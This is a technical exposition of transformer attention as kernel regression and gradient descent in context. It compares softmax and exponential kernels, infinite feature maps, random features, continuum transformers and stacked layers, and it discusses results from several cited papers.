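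So far all inputs have had length one, which makes the exponential and Gaussian kernels interchangeable. *Supervised learning pays attention* (Craig and Tibshirani, 2025) compares the weights the two kernels give without that assumption. For a query x and a key x_i, the exponential kernel is the Gaussian kernel times exp(‖x‖²/2σ²) and exp(‖x_i‖²/2σ²). The query factor appears in every term of the softmax numerator and denominator, so it cancels. The key factor differs between context points, so it remains. Softmax attention is therefore a Gaussian-weighted average in which each context point's weight is multiplied by exp(‖x_i‖²/2σ²) before normalization.

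Take σ = 1, a query at (1, 0), and context points at (1, 0) and (3, 0). Gaussian weights give 88% of the total to the first point, which coincides with the query. The softmax exponents are 1 and 3, so softmax attention gives 88% to the second point instead. The extra factor for a key of length 3 is exp(4.5), about 90, wherever the query is. A long key can still get little weight if it is far from the query. If the second point were at (−3, 0), it would have the same extra factor but would get only 1.8% of the softmax weight, because its distance from the query would be 4. Gaussian weights would give it 0.03%.

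Whatever the lengths, softmax attention still equals a step with the exponential kernel times τ(x) and is a weighted average of the labels. Only the Gaussian description fails, because the weights need not fall with distance. Craig and Tibshirani add that shifting every point by the same vector leaves Gaussian weights unchanged but alters softmax weights.

One remedy is to rescale all queries and keys to length one. Engineers already do this, under the name query-key normalisation, because it stabilises the training of large models. Wang and colleagues argue that it also makes softmax attention a proper local average, and *Local Linear Attention* (2025) gives the same equivalence. Dividing scores by √D, however, sets the kernel's squared width σ² to √D, which is 8 for 64-dimensional keys. For vectors of length one, this kernel is so wide that the nearest possible key gets only 1.28 times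 the weight of the farthest. A model that normalises its queries and keys therefore needs some other way to enlarge the scores to attend selectively.

*Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) keeps the lengths and changes the tokens instead. If each token also contains a constant 1 and all the products of pairs of input coordinates, the scores can include the missing squared terms, and softmax attention equals a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson estimator exactly. For a kernel that treats all directions alike, the constant and the squared length ‖x_i‖² are enough. W_K is linear and can't compute squares, so an earlier layer or the input encoding has to supply the squared terms. Goel and Bartlett leave open whether training would find such an encoding.

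### When the denominator is nearly constant

If the denominator has nearly the same value D₀ for all query points and contexts of interest, softmax attention is close to a kernel gradient step with the fixed rate η₀/D₀. A denominator 5% above D₀ makes the prediction about 5% smaller than the fixed-rate step would give.

A wide kernel guarantees that the softmax denominator varies little. For unit-length input vectors, every term of the denominator lies between exp(−1/σ²) and exp(1/σ²), so for a fixed number of terms, the largest possible denominator is exp(2/σ²) times the smallest. That ratio is 1.28 for σ² = 8 and 55 for σ² = 0.5. But a wide kernel also makes the attention weights nearly equal, so the output is close to the plain mean of the labels.

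The approximation can still hold with a narrower kernel if the context has many points spread evenly over the sphere, so that every query point has a similar set of neighbours. For 100 points drawn uniformly from a circle, the standard deviation of the denominator is about 11% of its mean when σ² = 0.5, and about 28% when σ = 0.2. Dragutinović and colleagues measured the same ratio on their classification contexts, which also have 100 points, but less evenly spread. In two and three dimensions, the best kernel width was small, in the range where the denominator varied most and a fixed learning rate is therefore the poorest substitute for it.

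Some heads in a real language model do have stable denominators, but like the wide kernel, these heads select very little. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Gibson argues that the denominator should settle near its mean when a head spreads its attention over many positions and its scores depend only weakly on which tokens are there. For six such heads, Gibson computed the denominator on 1,000 texts, keeping the position and the current token fixed. The values clustered around a central value, more tightly for some heads than for others. Program code produced outliers in two heads that favour common function words, which are rare in code. Otherwise, the clustering was good enough for Gibson to take the denominators from one sample text, treat them as constants, and approximate the six heads' joint output by a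 linear summary of the surrounding text.

When inputs are normally distributed, the softmax denominator varies enormously with the query x, but the output is linear in x. Suppose the inputs x_i are standard normal, the labels are y_i = w·x_i, and the context is very long. Weighting the input distribution by exp(x·x_i/σ²) moves its mean to x/σ² without changing its shape, so softmax attention predicts w·x/σ². *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this shift to reduce softmax attention to the linear case. The average term of the denominator is exp(‖x‖²/2σ⁴), and exponential attention, which does not divide by it, predicts a number larger by that factor. For σ = 1 and a query of length 3, the factor is 90.

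Here softmax attention is a very poor approximation to a gradient step with the exponential kernel, but in the limit of infinite context it exactly matches one with the plain dot product. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) bounds the gap for finite contexts. The gap shrinks as a power of the context length, with a smaller exponent when the inputs are more spread out. With a finite context, the output can't follow the straight line indefinitely because it has to stay within the range of the labels. In one dimension with σ = 1, matching the line at a query of 3 requires the weighted average of the inputs to be 3, but a sample of 100 standard normal numbers seldom contains even one that large.

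Even when the denominator varies, its exact form may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues note that exponential attention is unstable to train, so something has to control the size of the output. Mongaras and Larson replaced the softmax denominator with other ways of controlling it in language models of about 300 million parameters, trained on three text collections. Dividing the exponentially weighted sum of values by its norm gave the same loss curves as softmax. A gate, which scales the output by a separate factor, did slightly worse and had occasional spikes in the loss. Dividing by either the softmax denominator or the norm changes only the size of the sum, not its direction. But the norm depends on the values as well as the scores, so a head that divides by it no longer computes an average, and its effective learning rate depends on the labels.

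## Does the argument hold in an infinite-dimensional feature space?

The argument holds for the exponential kernel if the gradient step changes the function f directly instead of the weight matrix W. The earlier derivation used W, which would need infinitely many columns for this kernel, so it is not obvious that a gradient step on W still makes sense. With the step on f, exponential attention still computes the step exactly, and softmax attention again differs from it by the factor τ(x).

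### The infinite feature map

The exponential function has the power series exp(z) = 1 + z + z²/2! + z³/3! + …. For one-dimensional inputs, setting z = xx'/σ² gives

exp(xx'/σ²) = Σ_m (xx')ᵐ / (σ²ᵐ m!)

where m runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each term splits into a factor that depends on x and the same factor at x', so the features are

φ_m(x) = xᵐ / (σᵐ √(m!))

or, written out, φ(x) = (1, x/σ, x²/(σ²√2), x³/(σ³√6), …). With σ = 1, x = 1 and x' = 0.5, the first five products of features are 1, 0.5, 0.125, 0.0208 and 0.0026. They add up to 1.6484, and the exact kernel value is 1.6487. The sum always converges because φ(x) has infinitely many entries but a finite length, whose square is k(x, x) = exp(x²/σ²).

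With d input coordinates, there is one feature for every product of powers x₁^p₁ ⋯ x_d^p_d, equal to that product divided by σᵐ√(p₁! ⋯ p_d!), where m is its total degree. Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, use an expansion of this kind for the queries and keys of attention. They note that the RKHS of the symmetric version was already used in quantum mechanics under the name Bargmann space.

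No finite list of features could replace this one. The functions exp(x_i·x'/σ²) for different points x_i are linearly independent, so n distinct points have n linearly independent feature vectors, however large n is. The RKHS therefore contains a function that passes exactly through any labels at any finite set of distinct points. The kernel (x·x')² on the plane has only three features, so it can't do this for four points. (One gradient step doesn't reach the exact fit either, but the fit exists.)

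In practice, the high-degree features may hardly matter. For an input of length one, the share of the squared length of φ(x) that belongs to degree m is

exp(−1/σ²) · (1/σ²)ᵐ / m!

which is a Poisson distribution with mean 1/σ². At σ = 1, degrees 0 to 3 hold 98% of the total. At σ = 0.2 the distribution centres on degree 25, and the first four degrees hold almost nothing. A narrow kernel is thus the case in which the infinite feature map does real work. For unit-length vectors with 64 dimensions and σ² = 8, degrees 0 to 2 hold 99.97%, and they comprise 2,145 features. At σ² = 0.5, holding 98% takes degrees up to 5, and more than 11 million features.

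Wright and Gonzalez tested whether the infinite feature space helps real transformers. They trained translation models with other kernels in place of the exponential one but kept the query and key matrices. The BLEU scores below measure overlap with human translations (higher is better) and are averaged over five training runs.

| Kernel | Features | German–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
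| Exponential | Infinite | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian | Infinite | 30.3 | 35.6 |
| Exponentiated intersection | Infinite | 30.8 | 34.5 |
| Quadratic | Finite | 29.6 | 34.5 |

The intersection kernel used here takes the smaller of the two vectors' entries in each coordinate, sums them, and exponentiates the sum. Wright and Gonzalez interpret the results as a sign that transformers perform well partly because the feature space is infinite-dimensional, but the evidence is thin. The exponential and Gaussian kernels beat the quadratic kernel by 0.6 to 1.0 points. On English–French, however, the intersection kernel only matched the quadratic one, and on two sentiment-classification tasks the differences were too noisy to show which kernel was best.

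### A finite sum in place of a weight matrix

It is possible to write down any single entry of W. After one step from zero on one-dimensional inputs, entry m is

η Σ_i y_i x_iᵐ / (σᵐ √(m!))

a sum of the labels weighted by powers of the inputs. What nobody can do is store the whole list. But nobody needs it, because the context has only n points, and each step changes f only by adding multiples of k(x_1, ·), …, k(x_n, ·). Starting from zero, f therefore always has the form

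f = Σ_i a_i k(x_i, ·)

after any number of steps, and the n coefficients a_i determine it completely. For squared loss, a step changes each coefficient to

a_i + η(y_i − f(x_i))

and computing f(x_i) takes only kernel values between context points.

In the example with three points on a circle, three coefficients replace infinitely many weights. One step with η = 0.138 sets the coefficients to 0.138, 0 and −0.138. A second step barely changes the outer coefficients and sets the middle one to −0.045, which reduces the error that the first step created at 60°.

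The gradient always lies in the span of the functions k(x_i, ·). To see why, suppose g is orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, g(x_i) = ⟨g, k(x_i, ·)⟩ = 0, so adding g to f changes no prediction on the context and leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along g.

### The proof for functions

A proof for the exponential kernel should not depend on a list of features. Gradient descent on a function f does not need one, because the reproducing property makes k(x_i, ·) the gradient of f(x_i) with respect to f.

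Evaluation at a point is where infinite dimensions could cause trouble, and in other function spaces they do. Take functions on an interval and measure size by the integral of the square. A spike of height 1 can be as narrow as one likes, so it can change f(x_i) by 1 while its size is practically zero. Evaluation at a point then has no gradient, since there is no limit to how fast the value can rise for a change of given size. An RKHS rules this out. The reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

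|h(x_i)| ≤ ‖h‖ √k(x_i, x_i)

For the exponential kernel with σ² = 0.5 and inputs of length one, √k(x_i, x_i) is 2.72, so changing f(x_i) by 1 requires an h with norm at least 0.37.

The chain rule supplies the rest. A loss on the context is an ordinary function ℓ(z_1, …, z_n) of the n numbers z_i = f(x_i), so its gradient is

∇L(f) = Σ_i (∂ℓ/∂z_i) k(x_i, ·)

Neither φ nor its dimension appears in this argument. Dragutinović and colleagues make the same argument for cross-entropy, with one function per class, and arrive at the classification formula derived earlier.

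They present this proof as an extension of *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data* (Wang, Convertino and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as showing the result for finite-dimensional kernels. The two treatments differ less than that description suggests. Wang, Convertino and colleagues write the model as f(x) = Aψ(x) + b, where ψ is the feature map, and differentiate the loss with respect to each row of the matrix A. In their May 2025 revision, they write that the number of features "could be infinite, in principle", but their derivation still handles A as a matrix. If we read each row of A as an element of the feature space, the derivative of its product with ψ(x_i) is still ψ(x_i), so the update is the same. The formula was therefore already right for the exponential kernel, and the functional proof supplies the justification that the matrix notation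 leaves out.

The two papers also represent classes differently, and this affects the attention layer. Dragutinović and colleagues use a 1 in the position of the correct class. Wang, Convertino and colleagues give each class c a learned embedding vector w_c and score it by w_c·f(x). Leaving out the bias b, one step from zero then gives

f₁(x) = (η/n) Σ_i (w_{y_i} − w̄) k(x_i, x)

where w_{y_i} is the embedding of the correct class of x_i and w̄ is the average of all the class embeddings. The average doesn't cancel here in general. Its contribution to the score of class c is proportional to w_c·w̄, which can differ from class to class. Their construction therefore subtracts w̄ from each label before the attention layer. If the embeddings happen to average zero, the values are simply the embeddings of the labels, which is how language models usually represent tokens.

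### Random features

A different way to deal with the infinite feature map is to approximate it by a finite one. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed the standard method in 2007. For the Gaussian kernel, draw R random vectors w_r from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/σ² in every direction, and use the 2R features

cos(w_r·x)/√R and sin(w_r·x)/√R

Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product of the features of x and x' is the average of cos(w_r·(x − x')) over the R draws. The expected value of each cosine is the Gaussian kernel. With these features, W is an ordinary matrix with 2R columns. A gradient step on W approximates the kernel gradient step and, for a fixed context and query point, converges to it as R grows.

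The standard deviation of the estimated similarity is

(1 − k²)/√(2R)

where k is the true Gaussian similarity. It is zero when the points coincide. For two points at distance 1, with σ = 1, the true value is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.045 with R = 100. Reducing it to 0.0045 takes R = 10,000, because the error falls only with the square root of R. The formula doesn't contain the input dimension d, but it concerns one pair of points. To guarantee an error below ε for all pairs in a region at once, R has to grow roughly in proportion to d/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor.

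For distant points, the true similarity is close to zero and the error is close to its maximum, 0.07 for R = 100. All context points share the same random draws, so their errors need not cancel. If 100 context points are close together and far from the query, their errors can easily add 7 or −7 to a sum in which a point identical to the query contributes only 1. This is a serious drawback for narrow kernels, which are meant to ignore distant points.

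Dividing by an approximate softmax denominator makes matters worse, since a sum of noisy cosines can be close to zero or negative. Some approximations of softmax attention, such as the Performer of 2020, use positive features instead. For the exponential kernel one can draw w from a standard normal distribution and take exp(w·x/σ − ‖x‖²/2σ²), whose average product over w is exactly exp(x·x'/σ²). The relative standard deviation over R draws is

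√[(exp(‖x + x'‖²/σ²) − 1)/R]

so the estimate is now exact for opposite points and worst for coincident ones. For coincident points of length one and σ = 1, a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 features. At σ² = 0.5 it takes about 300,000. Exponential attention needs none of them, because it evaluates the kernel directly.

### Inputs that are themselves functions

So far the inputs have been finite-dimensional vectors, and only their features were infinite-dimensional. In a second extension, the inputs and labels are functions. An input might be the temperature at every point of a plate now, and its label the temperature at every point one second later. The context consists of pairs (f_i, u_i) produced by one unknown operator, which is a map from functions to functions. This problem arises in solving partial differential equations, and researchers have built networks for it, including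 continuum transformers, whose tokens are functions. The two extensions are independent. For example, a linear kernel ⟨f, f'⟩ on functions has infinite-dimensional inputs but adds no further features.

Mishra, Patel and Tewari (2025), in *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent*, carry the gradient argument over to this setting. They need a kernel whose values are operators instead of numbers, because it has to act on a label that is a function. An operator-valued kernel κ(f, f') must satisfy two conditions that correspond to the ones for ordinary kernels:

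- κ(f, f') is the adjoint of κ(f', f), which for matrices means the transpose;
- the double sum Σ_i Σ_j ⟨κ(f_i, f_j)u_i, u_j⟩ is never negative.

Their experiments use kernels of the form

κ(f, f')u = k_x(f, f') · (u smoothed by k_y)

Here k_x is an ordinary kernel that compares the two input functions, and k_y is an ordinary kernel on points in space that blurs the label. If k_x(f_i, f) = 0.5, example i contributes half of a blurred copy of u_i to the prediction for f.

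Gradient descent now changes an operator O. For squared error, one step with learning rate r leads from O to

O + r Σ_i κ(f_i, ·)(u_i − Of_i)

and from O = 0 the prediction for a new input f is r Σ_i κ(f_i, f)u_i. This is the familiar formula with functions for labels. Theorem 3.1 of Mishra and colleagues states that a continuum transformer can compute these steps exactly, for any operator-valued kernel. The query and key maps are the identity, the value map passes on the label part multiplied by −r, and the attention weight between examples i and j is κ(f_i, f_j). Layer by layer, the label slot of the query token then holds minus the prediction after the corresponding number of steps.

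The theorem does not cover softmax attention. The paper's architecture is general enough to include it, since a softmax weight is a number and multiplying a function by a number is an operator. But the theorem requires each weight to equal κ(f_i, f_j), and a softmax weight also depends on the other examples through the denominator. The theorem is the counterpart of the result for exponential attention, although the paper's title refers to continuum transformers and does not mention this restriction.

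In their first experiment, Mishra and colleagues set the weights by hand as in the theorem and drew random operators from four different kernels. They compared 250-layer transformers whose attention used each of the four kernels, and repeated the comparison for 50 operators. When the attention kernel matched the kernel that generated the data, the loss kept falling with depth and the predictions were the best in the deep limit. This confirms the construction and the advantage of the right kernel, but the experiment did not involve any training.

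The second experiment trained the query and key maps and kept the value maps in the form given in the theorem. Each context had 25 examples on grids of 64 by 64 points, so each "function" was a list of 4,096 numbers. Training ran for 10 epochs on 128 samples, with five repetitions. The theory predicts that the query and key maps in every layer can settle at multiples of one common operator, which depends on the distribution of the inputs. They could not compute that operator, so they measured whether the learned maps in ten randomly chosen layers agreed with one another. The average cosine similarity approached 1 for all four choices of k_x, including three that violate an assumption of the theorem.

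This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because maps can agree with one another without agreeing with the predicted operator. The theorem is also weaker than a convergence result. It shows that parameters of the predicted form can make the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily small, but not that training reaches such parameters or that they minimize the loss. The theorem's assumption about attention weights holds for softmax, whose weights depend only on inner products of queries and keys. But a softmax layer with such parameters would not perform the operator gradient step of Theorem 3.1, and neither experiment used softmax weights.

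### When queries and keys differ

The proofs above all require a kernel, and a trained layer may not have one. With general W_Q and W_K, the attention weight is exp(xᵀAx'), where x is the query point, x' is a context point, and A is W_QᵀW_K restricted to the inputs, with any scaling absorbed. If A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, it can be written as BᵀB. The exponent is then (Bx)·(Bx'), so the weight is the exponential kernel applied to the transformed inputs Bx and Bx'.

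If A has a negative eigenvalue, the similarity can fail to be a kernel. For one-dimensional inputs and A = −1, the points 1 and −1 each have similarity exp(−1) = 0.37 to themselves and exp(1) = 2.72 to each other. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −1, the double sum from the definition of a kernel is 2(0.37) − 2(2.72) = −4.7. The same calculation works for any symmetric A with a negative eigenvalue if the inputs include a corresponding eigenvector and its opposite, as they do on a sphere.

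If A is not symmetric, similarity is no longer mutual. Suppose W_K is the identity and W_Q rotates points on the unit circle by 90°. A query at 20° gives a context point at 110° a weight of 2.72, but a query at 110° gives a context point at 20° a weight of 0.37. Wang, Convertino and colleagues mention the symmetry of kernels as one reason their basic derivation doesn't fit the softmax attention of most transformers.

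Wright and Gonzalez replace the RKHS with a pair of reproducing kernel Banach spaces. A Banach space has a norm but not necessarily an inner product. One space contains functions of the query and the other contains functions of the key, and a pairing ⟨f, g⟩ between the two spaces takes over the role of the inner product. The reproducing property splits in two:

⟨f, κ(x, ·)⟩ = f(x) and ⟨κ(·, x'), g⟩ = g(x')

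where κ(x, x') is the attention weight before division. The infinite feature map survives, with the same power series applied to W_Q x on one side and W_K x' on the other.

The gradient argument does not carry over unchanged. The first property still gives the rate at which f(x) changes with f, but κ(x, ·), which would be the gradient, is a function of the key. It lies in the other space, so it can't be added to f. Wright and Gonzalez's representer theorem has a similar complication. In an RKHS, by the usual representer theorems, the function with the best trade-off between fit and norm is a finite sum of kernel functions. In their setting, the finite sum gives the derivative of the norm at the solution, not the solution itself. Their learning problem also differs, because they learn a response for every query–key pair during training, whereas in-context learning predicts a label from a context.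 Their theory therefore provides function spaces for asymmetric attention but no gradient step.

For a single step, there is a simpler way out. Let g be a function on the space where queries and keys live, with the ordinary exponential kernel exp(z·z'), and fit it to the labels at the keys, using the loss

½ Σ_i (g(W_K x_i) − y_i)²

One gradient step from zero gives g₁(z) = η Σ_i y_i exp(z·W_K x_i). For any W_Q and W_K, evaluating g₁ at z = W_Q x gives exactly the output of exponential attention. So asymmetric attention still performs a kernel gradient step, but it fits the function at one set of points and evaluates it at another. In the rotation example, the layer fits g correctly at the context points but returns the value of g at 110° for a query at 20°.

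How well such a layer predicts depends on how closely W_Q and W_K agree on the inputs, which has to be measured for each trained model. The argument is harder to extend to repeated steps. The second step needs the errors y_i − g₁(W_K x_i), but a context token acting as a query receives g₁(W_Q x_i), so the next layer would start from the wrong errors unless the two values of g₁ are equal.

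## Do stacked layers perform repeated steps?

A stack of exponential attention layers can perform any number of kernel gradient steps exactly, one per layer. A stack of softmax layers can do something similar and is less likely to diverge, but as depth increases its predictions approach a different function. Trained transformers often achieve more per layer than one such step would.

### One step per layer

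Starting from f₀ = 0, the kernel gradient steps for squared loss are

f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + r Σ_i (y_i − f_ℓ(x_i)) k(x_i, x)

where r is the learning rate. The first step needs only the labels. Every later step needs the current errors y_i − f_ℓ(x_i), so the context tokens have to carry those errors from layer to layer. They can do this because each attention layer updates the context tokens along with the query token.

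Cheng and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that this works for any kernel. Let s_i be the number in the label slot of context token i, and s the number in the label slot of the query token. At the input, s_i = y_i and s = 0. Each layer uses the matrices of the one-step construction with −r in place of η, and adds its output to its input:

s_j ← s_j − r Σ_i s_i k(x_i, x_j)

s ← s − r Σ_i s_i k(x_i, x)

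The claim is that after ℓ layers s_i = y_i − f_ℓ(x_i) and s = −f_ℓ(x). It holds at the input, because f₀ = 0. Suppose it holds after ℓ layers. The next layer then changes the query slot to

−f_ℓ(x) − r Σ_i (y_i − f_ℓ(x_i)) k(x_i, x) = −f_{ℓ+1}(x)

and the same calculation at x_j changes s_j to y_j − f_{ℓ+1}(x_j). By induction the claim holds at every depth, and reversing the sign of the query slot gives the prediction. The learning rate can differ between layers.

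### Where the steps lead

Let K be the matrix of similarities k(x_i, x_j) between context points, y the vector of labels, and k_x the vector of similarities k(x_i, x) to the query. With the same r in every layer, each layer multiplies the vector of errors by I − rK. After ℓ layers the errors are (I − rK)^ℓ y, and the prediction is

r k_xᵀ [I + (I − rK) + … + (I − rK)^{ℓ−1}] y

This geometric series converges for all labels if every eigenvalue of I − rK lies strictly between −1 and 1. K is invertible for the exponential kernel with distinct context points, so the condition is 0 < r < 2/λ_max(K), where λ_max(K) is the largest eigenvalue of K. The errors then tend to zero, and the prediction tends to k_xᵀK⁻¹y, which is exact kernel regression.

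Cheng and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that an infinitely deep stack is Bayes-optimal if its attention kernel matches the kernel that generated the labels. It assumes that the labels come from a Gaussian process with kernel k, so the labels at any set of points are jointly normal with mean zero and covariances k(x_i, x_j). Given the context labels, the expected label at x is then k_xᵀK⁻¹y, which is also the stack's prediction when its attention kernel is k. Predicting the expected label minimizes the expected squared error.

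The printed proof gives a different condition on the step size, r < ‖K‖₂, where ‖K‖₂ equals λ_max(K). This can't be right, because in the earlier example with three points on a circle, λ_max(K) is 10.15, so the condition would allow r = 10, but the iteration diverges for any r above 0.197. With r = 0.138, it converges quickly. The first five predictions at 20° are 0.88, 0.67, 0.79, 0.75 and 0.77, and the limit is 0.77.

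Under the correct condition, a longer context can lower the limit on r. If each of the three points appears ten times, λ_max(K) rises to 101.5 and the limit falls to 0.0197. A trained layer has a fixed r, so a stack that works well on short contexts can diverge on long ones.

### The softmax limit

With softmax attention, each update also contains the factor τ. One layer now multiplies the errors by I − rD⁻¹K, where D is the diagonal matrix of softmax denominators at the context points, D_i = Σ_j k(x_j, x_i).

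The eigenvalues of D⁻¹K lie between 0 and 1. They are real and nonnegative because D⁻¹K has the same eigenvalues as D^{−1/2}KD^{−1/2}, which is symmetric and positive semidefinite. None exceeds 1 because the entries in each row of D⁻¹K are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying a vector by this matrix therefore replaces each entry with a weighted average of the vector's entries, which can't exceed the largest entry in absolute value. Any r between 0 and 2 is thus stable for any context, regardless of length. Repeating the three points ten times doesn't affect stability, since the extra similarity appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

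The limit of the predictions is

τ(x) k_xᵀ(D⁻¹K)⁻¹y = τ(x) k_xᵀK⁻¹Dy

At a context point x_j, k_xᵀK⁻¹ picks out the j-th entry of Dy, which is D_j y_j, and multiplying by τ(x_j) = 1/D_j cancels the denominator D_j, leaving y_j. The limit therefore fits every label in the context. At any other query point, the limit is the kernel regression prediction from the scaled labels D_j y_j, divided by the denominator at the query point. This agrees with ordinary kernel regression if the denominators at the context points and the query point are all equal, but not in general.

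| Query | One exponential layer, r = 0.138 | Infinitely many | One softmax layer, r = 1 | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 240° | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.73 | −0.74 |

At 240°, adding softmax layers hardly changes the prediction, which stays more than twice as large as that of kernel regression. Both limits fit all three labels exactly, so they differ only between the context points. If every label were 10, the softmax limit would be 10 at every query point, because K and D give the same result when multiplied by a vector of ones. Kernel regression does not generally predict a constant when all the labels are equal.

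The softmax iteration is exact gradient descent on a different problem, with kernel τ(x)τ(x')k(x, x') and loss ½ Σ_i D_i(f(x_i) − y_i)². In the gradient, the weight D_i cancels τ(x_i), leaving the softmax update. Both the kernel and the loss depend on the context inputs. The limit is not Bayes-optimal for labels from a Gaussian process with kernel k because the stack is fitting with a different kernel.

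### Recovering ordinary kernel regression

The softmax limit would return to k_xᵀK⁻¹y if each label were divided by its own denominator before the first layer and the final prediction were multiplied by the denominator at the query point. Softmax attention can't easily make these corrections alone, because its output doesn't directly give the denominator.

In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) use the feedforward layers between attention layers to do the missing arithmetic. They add a dummy token at the origin to recover the denominators, and include each input's squared length in its token. They target kernel ridge regression, which replaces K with K + λI so that the fit need not pass exactly through noisy labels. The construction uses two transformer blocks per iteration and five more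 to prepare the input and read out the answer. For a prediction error of at most ε on bounded data, the depth grows like log(1/ε) and the feedforward width like √(n/ε).

In numerical analysis, dividing a linear system by D is a form of preconditioning, which usually speeds up convergence. Here it doesn't seem to, but it does allow one learning rate to suit many contexts. Yan and colleagues found that without the division, the largest stable learning rate fell substantially as the context grew, whereas with it the rate stayed nearly constant. Both versions needed about the same number of iterations to reach a given accuracy. In the three-point example, the division also barely changes the speed at the best fixed learning rate, which depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. That ratio is 2.18 for K and 2.22 for D⁻¹K.

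### Four kinds of attention compared

Cheng and colleagues trained small transformers to test whether matching the attention to the labels matters in practice. They drew inputs from the unit sphere in five dimensions and labels from Gaussian processes based on three similarity functions: the dot product, its exponential, and its positive part, relu(x·x'). They trained models with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention for each type of label. They varied the context from 2 to 14 examples in three-layer models, then varied the depth from one to eight layers with 6 or 14 examples.

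Among the non-softmax types, attention whose kernel matched the one that generated the labels had the lowest error, as Proposition 2 suggests. But on labels from the exponential kernel, three softmax layers had lower error than three exponential layers for contexts of 6 to 14 examples. For 14 examples, the gap was very small at six or more layers. For 6 examples, exponential attention was the most accurate at five or more layers.

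Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax attention is more "iteration efficient" but less "statistically efficient" than the kernel gradient step, meaning that it gets close to its answer in fewer layers but makes poorer use of a small number of examples. The softmax limit plausibly explains the lower statistical efficiency, because a deep softmax stack of the constructed kind approaches the wrong function for these labels. The higher iteration efficiency is harder to explain, because Yan and colleagues found no general speed-up from the denominator. One possible explanation is that a trained exponential layer needs a learning rate small enough for the most crowded contexts in training, while the denominator adjusts the softmax rate to each context. But the trained models could also transform their inputs between layers, so they need not follow either idealised iteration.

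The ReLU results fit the theory less well. On ReLU labels, the error of ReLU attention stayed well above the Bayes-optimal level, and extra layers didn't appear to close the gap. The function relu(x·x') isn't positive semidefinite, so Cheng and colleagues replaced the negative eigenvalues of the similarity matrix with their absolute values to get a valid covariance. They suspect that a single attention head can't easily reproduce that operation.

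If one head uses kernel k₁ and another uses k₂, their outputs add up to a gradient step whose kernel is a weighted sum of k₁ and k₂. Proposition 3 extends the optimality result to such sums. In an experiment with 14 examples, a model with one linear and one exponential head matched the better single-head model on purely linear and purely exponential labels. It beat both single-head models when two input coordinates contributed linearly and the other three exponentially. Cheng and colleagues retrained the model for each kind of label, so the experiment shows that one architecture can fit all three kinds, but it doesn't test whether one set of trained weights can.

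### Does training find the repeated step?

Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the training loss of a stack of attention layers constrained to leave the inputs unchanged. It assumes that the attention weights depend only on dot products of queries and keys, which covers softmax, and that the distribution of inputs and labels has no preferred direction after a linear change of coordinates given by a matrix Σ. Under these conditions, the loss has stationary points (points where its gradient is zero) at which every layer's query and key matrices are multiples of Σ^{−1/2}, which undoes the stretching of the inputs. Each layer then takes a kernel gradient step on the rescaled inputs for exponential attention, or the version of that step with τ for softmax.

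A stationary point may be a minimum or a saddle that training passes by. To find out which points training reaches, Cheng and colleagues trained three-layer models on contexts of 30 examples with stretched inputs. They took the product of the query and key matrices, undid the stretching, and measured how far the result was from a multiple of the identity, relative to the result's size. For most combinations of label kernel and attention, this distance kept falling towards zero in all three layers. In two combinations, it stalled at about 0.2 for some matrices.

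A distance of 0.2 can make the kernel noticeably narrower in one direction than in the others. For example, a five-by-five diagonal matrix has this distance if four of its entries are equal and the fifth is 57% larger. Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the optimizer had got stuck or had found a different stationary point. The experiments are also a limited test because the zeros in the label blocks of the matrices were built in, and training only had to find the remaining blocks.

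Theorem 2 lets each layer change the inputs as well as the labels. The stationary points have the same query and key matrices, but now the layer also updates

x_j ← x_j + a Σ_i w_ij x_i

where w_ij is the attention weight of token j on context token i, and a is a number that can differ between layers. With softmax attention, the sum is a weighted average of the context inputs near x_j. A positive a adds a multiple of that average to x_j, and a negative a subtracts one.

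The induction still holds after this change, in a modified form. Every token, including the query, goes through the same transformation, so for a given context the transformed inputs are functions of the original ones. With exponential attention, each layer therefore still takes a kernel gradient step on the original loss. But each layer compares transformed inputs, so the kernel and its RKHS change from layer to layer. In the experiments, a was often nonzero. Cheng and colleagues note that, for this reason, attention that doesn't match the label kernel might still reach the Bayes-optimal prediction. They leave open what the transformation achieves for nonlinear attention. In one of these runs, matrices also stalled at about 0.2.

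Zhang and Cao prove what training converges to for a single softmax layer in a classification setting where the labels enter the attention scores. They trained the layer to reproduce the result of a plain gradient step, but it learned a normalized gradient step instead and could not bring its training loss to zero.

### Changing the inputs speeds up linear regression

For linear attention, the purpose of the input transformation is better understood. von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model, which applied the same layer twice, and a five-layer model on linear regression. Both had a lower loss than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they call GD++ matched them almost perfectly. It takes a gradient step and also transforms every input by

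x_j ← (I − γXXᵀ)x_j

where the columns of X are the context inputs and γ is a number learned in training.

Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a learning rate small enough for the direction with the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ makes very slow progress in the direction with the smallest. The transformation replaces each eigenvalue λ by λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, eigenvalues of 5 and 0.1 become 1.25 and 0.098, so their ratio falls from 50 to about 13. The trained two-layer models had a γ of 0.099 for contexts of 25 examples, close to the value that reduces this ratio the most.

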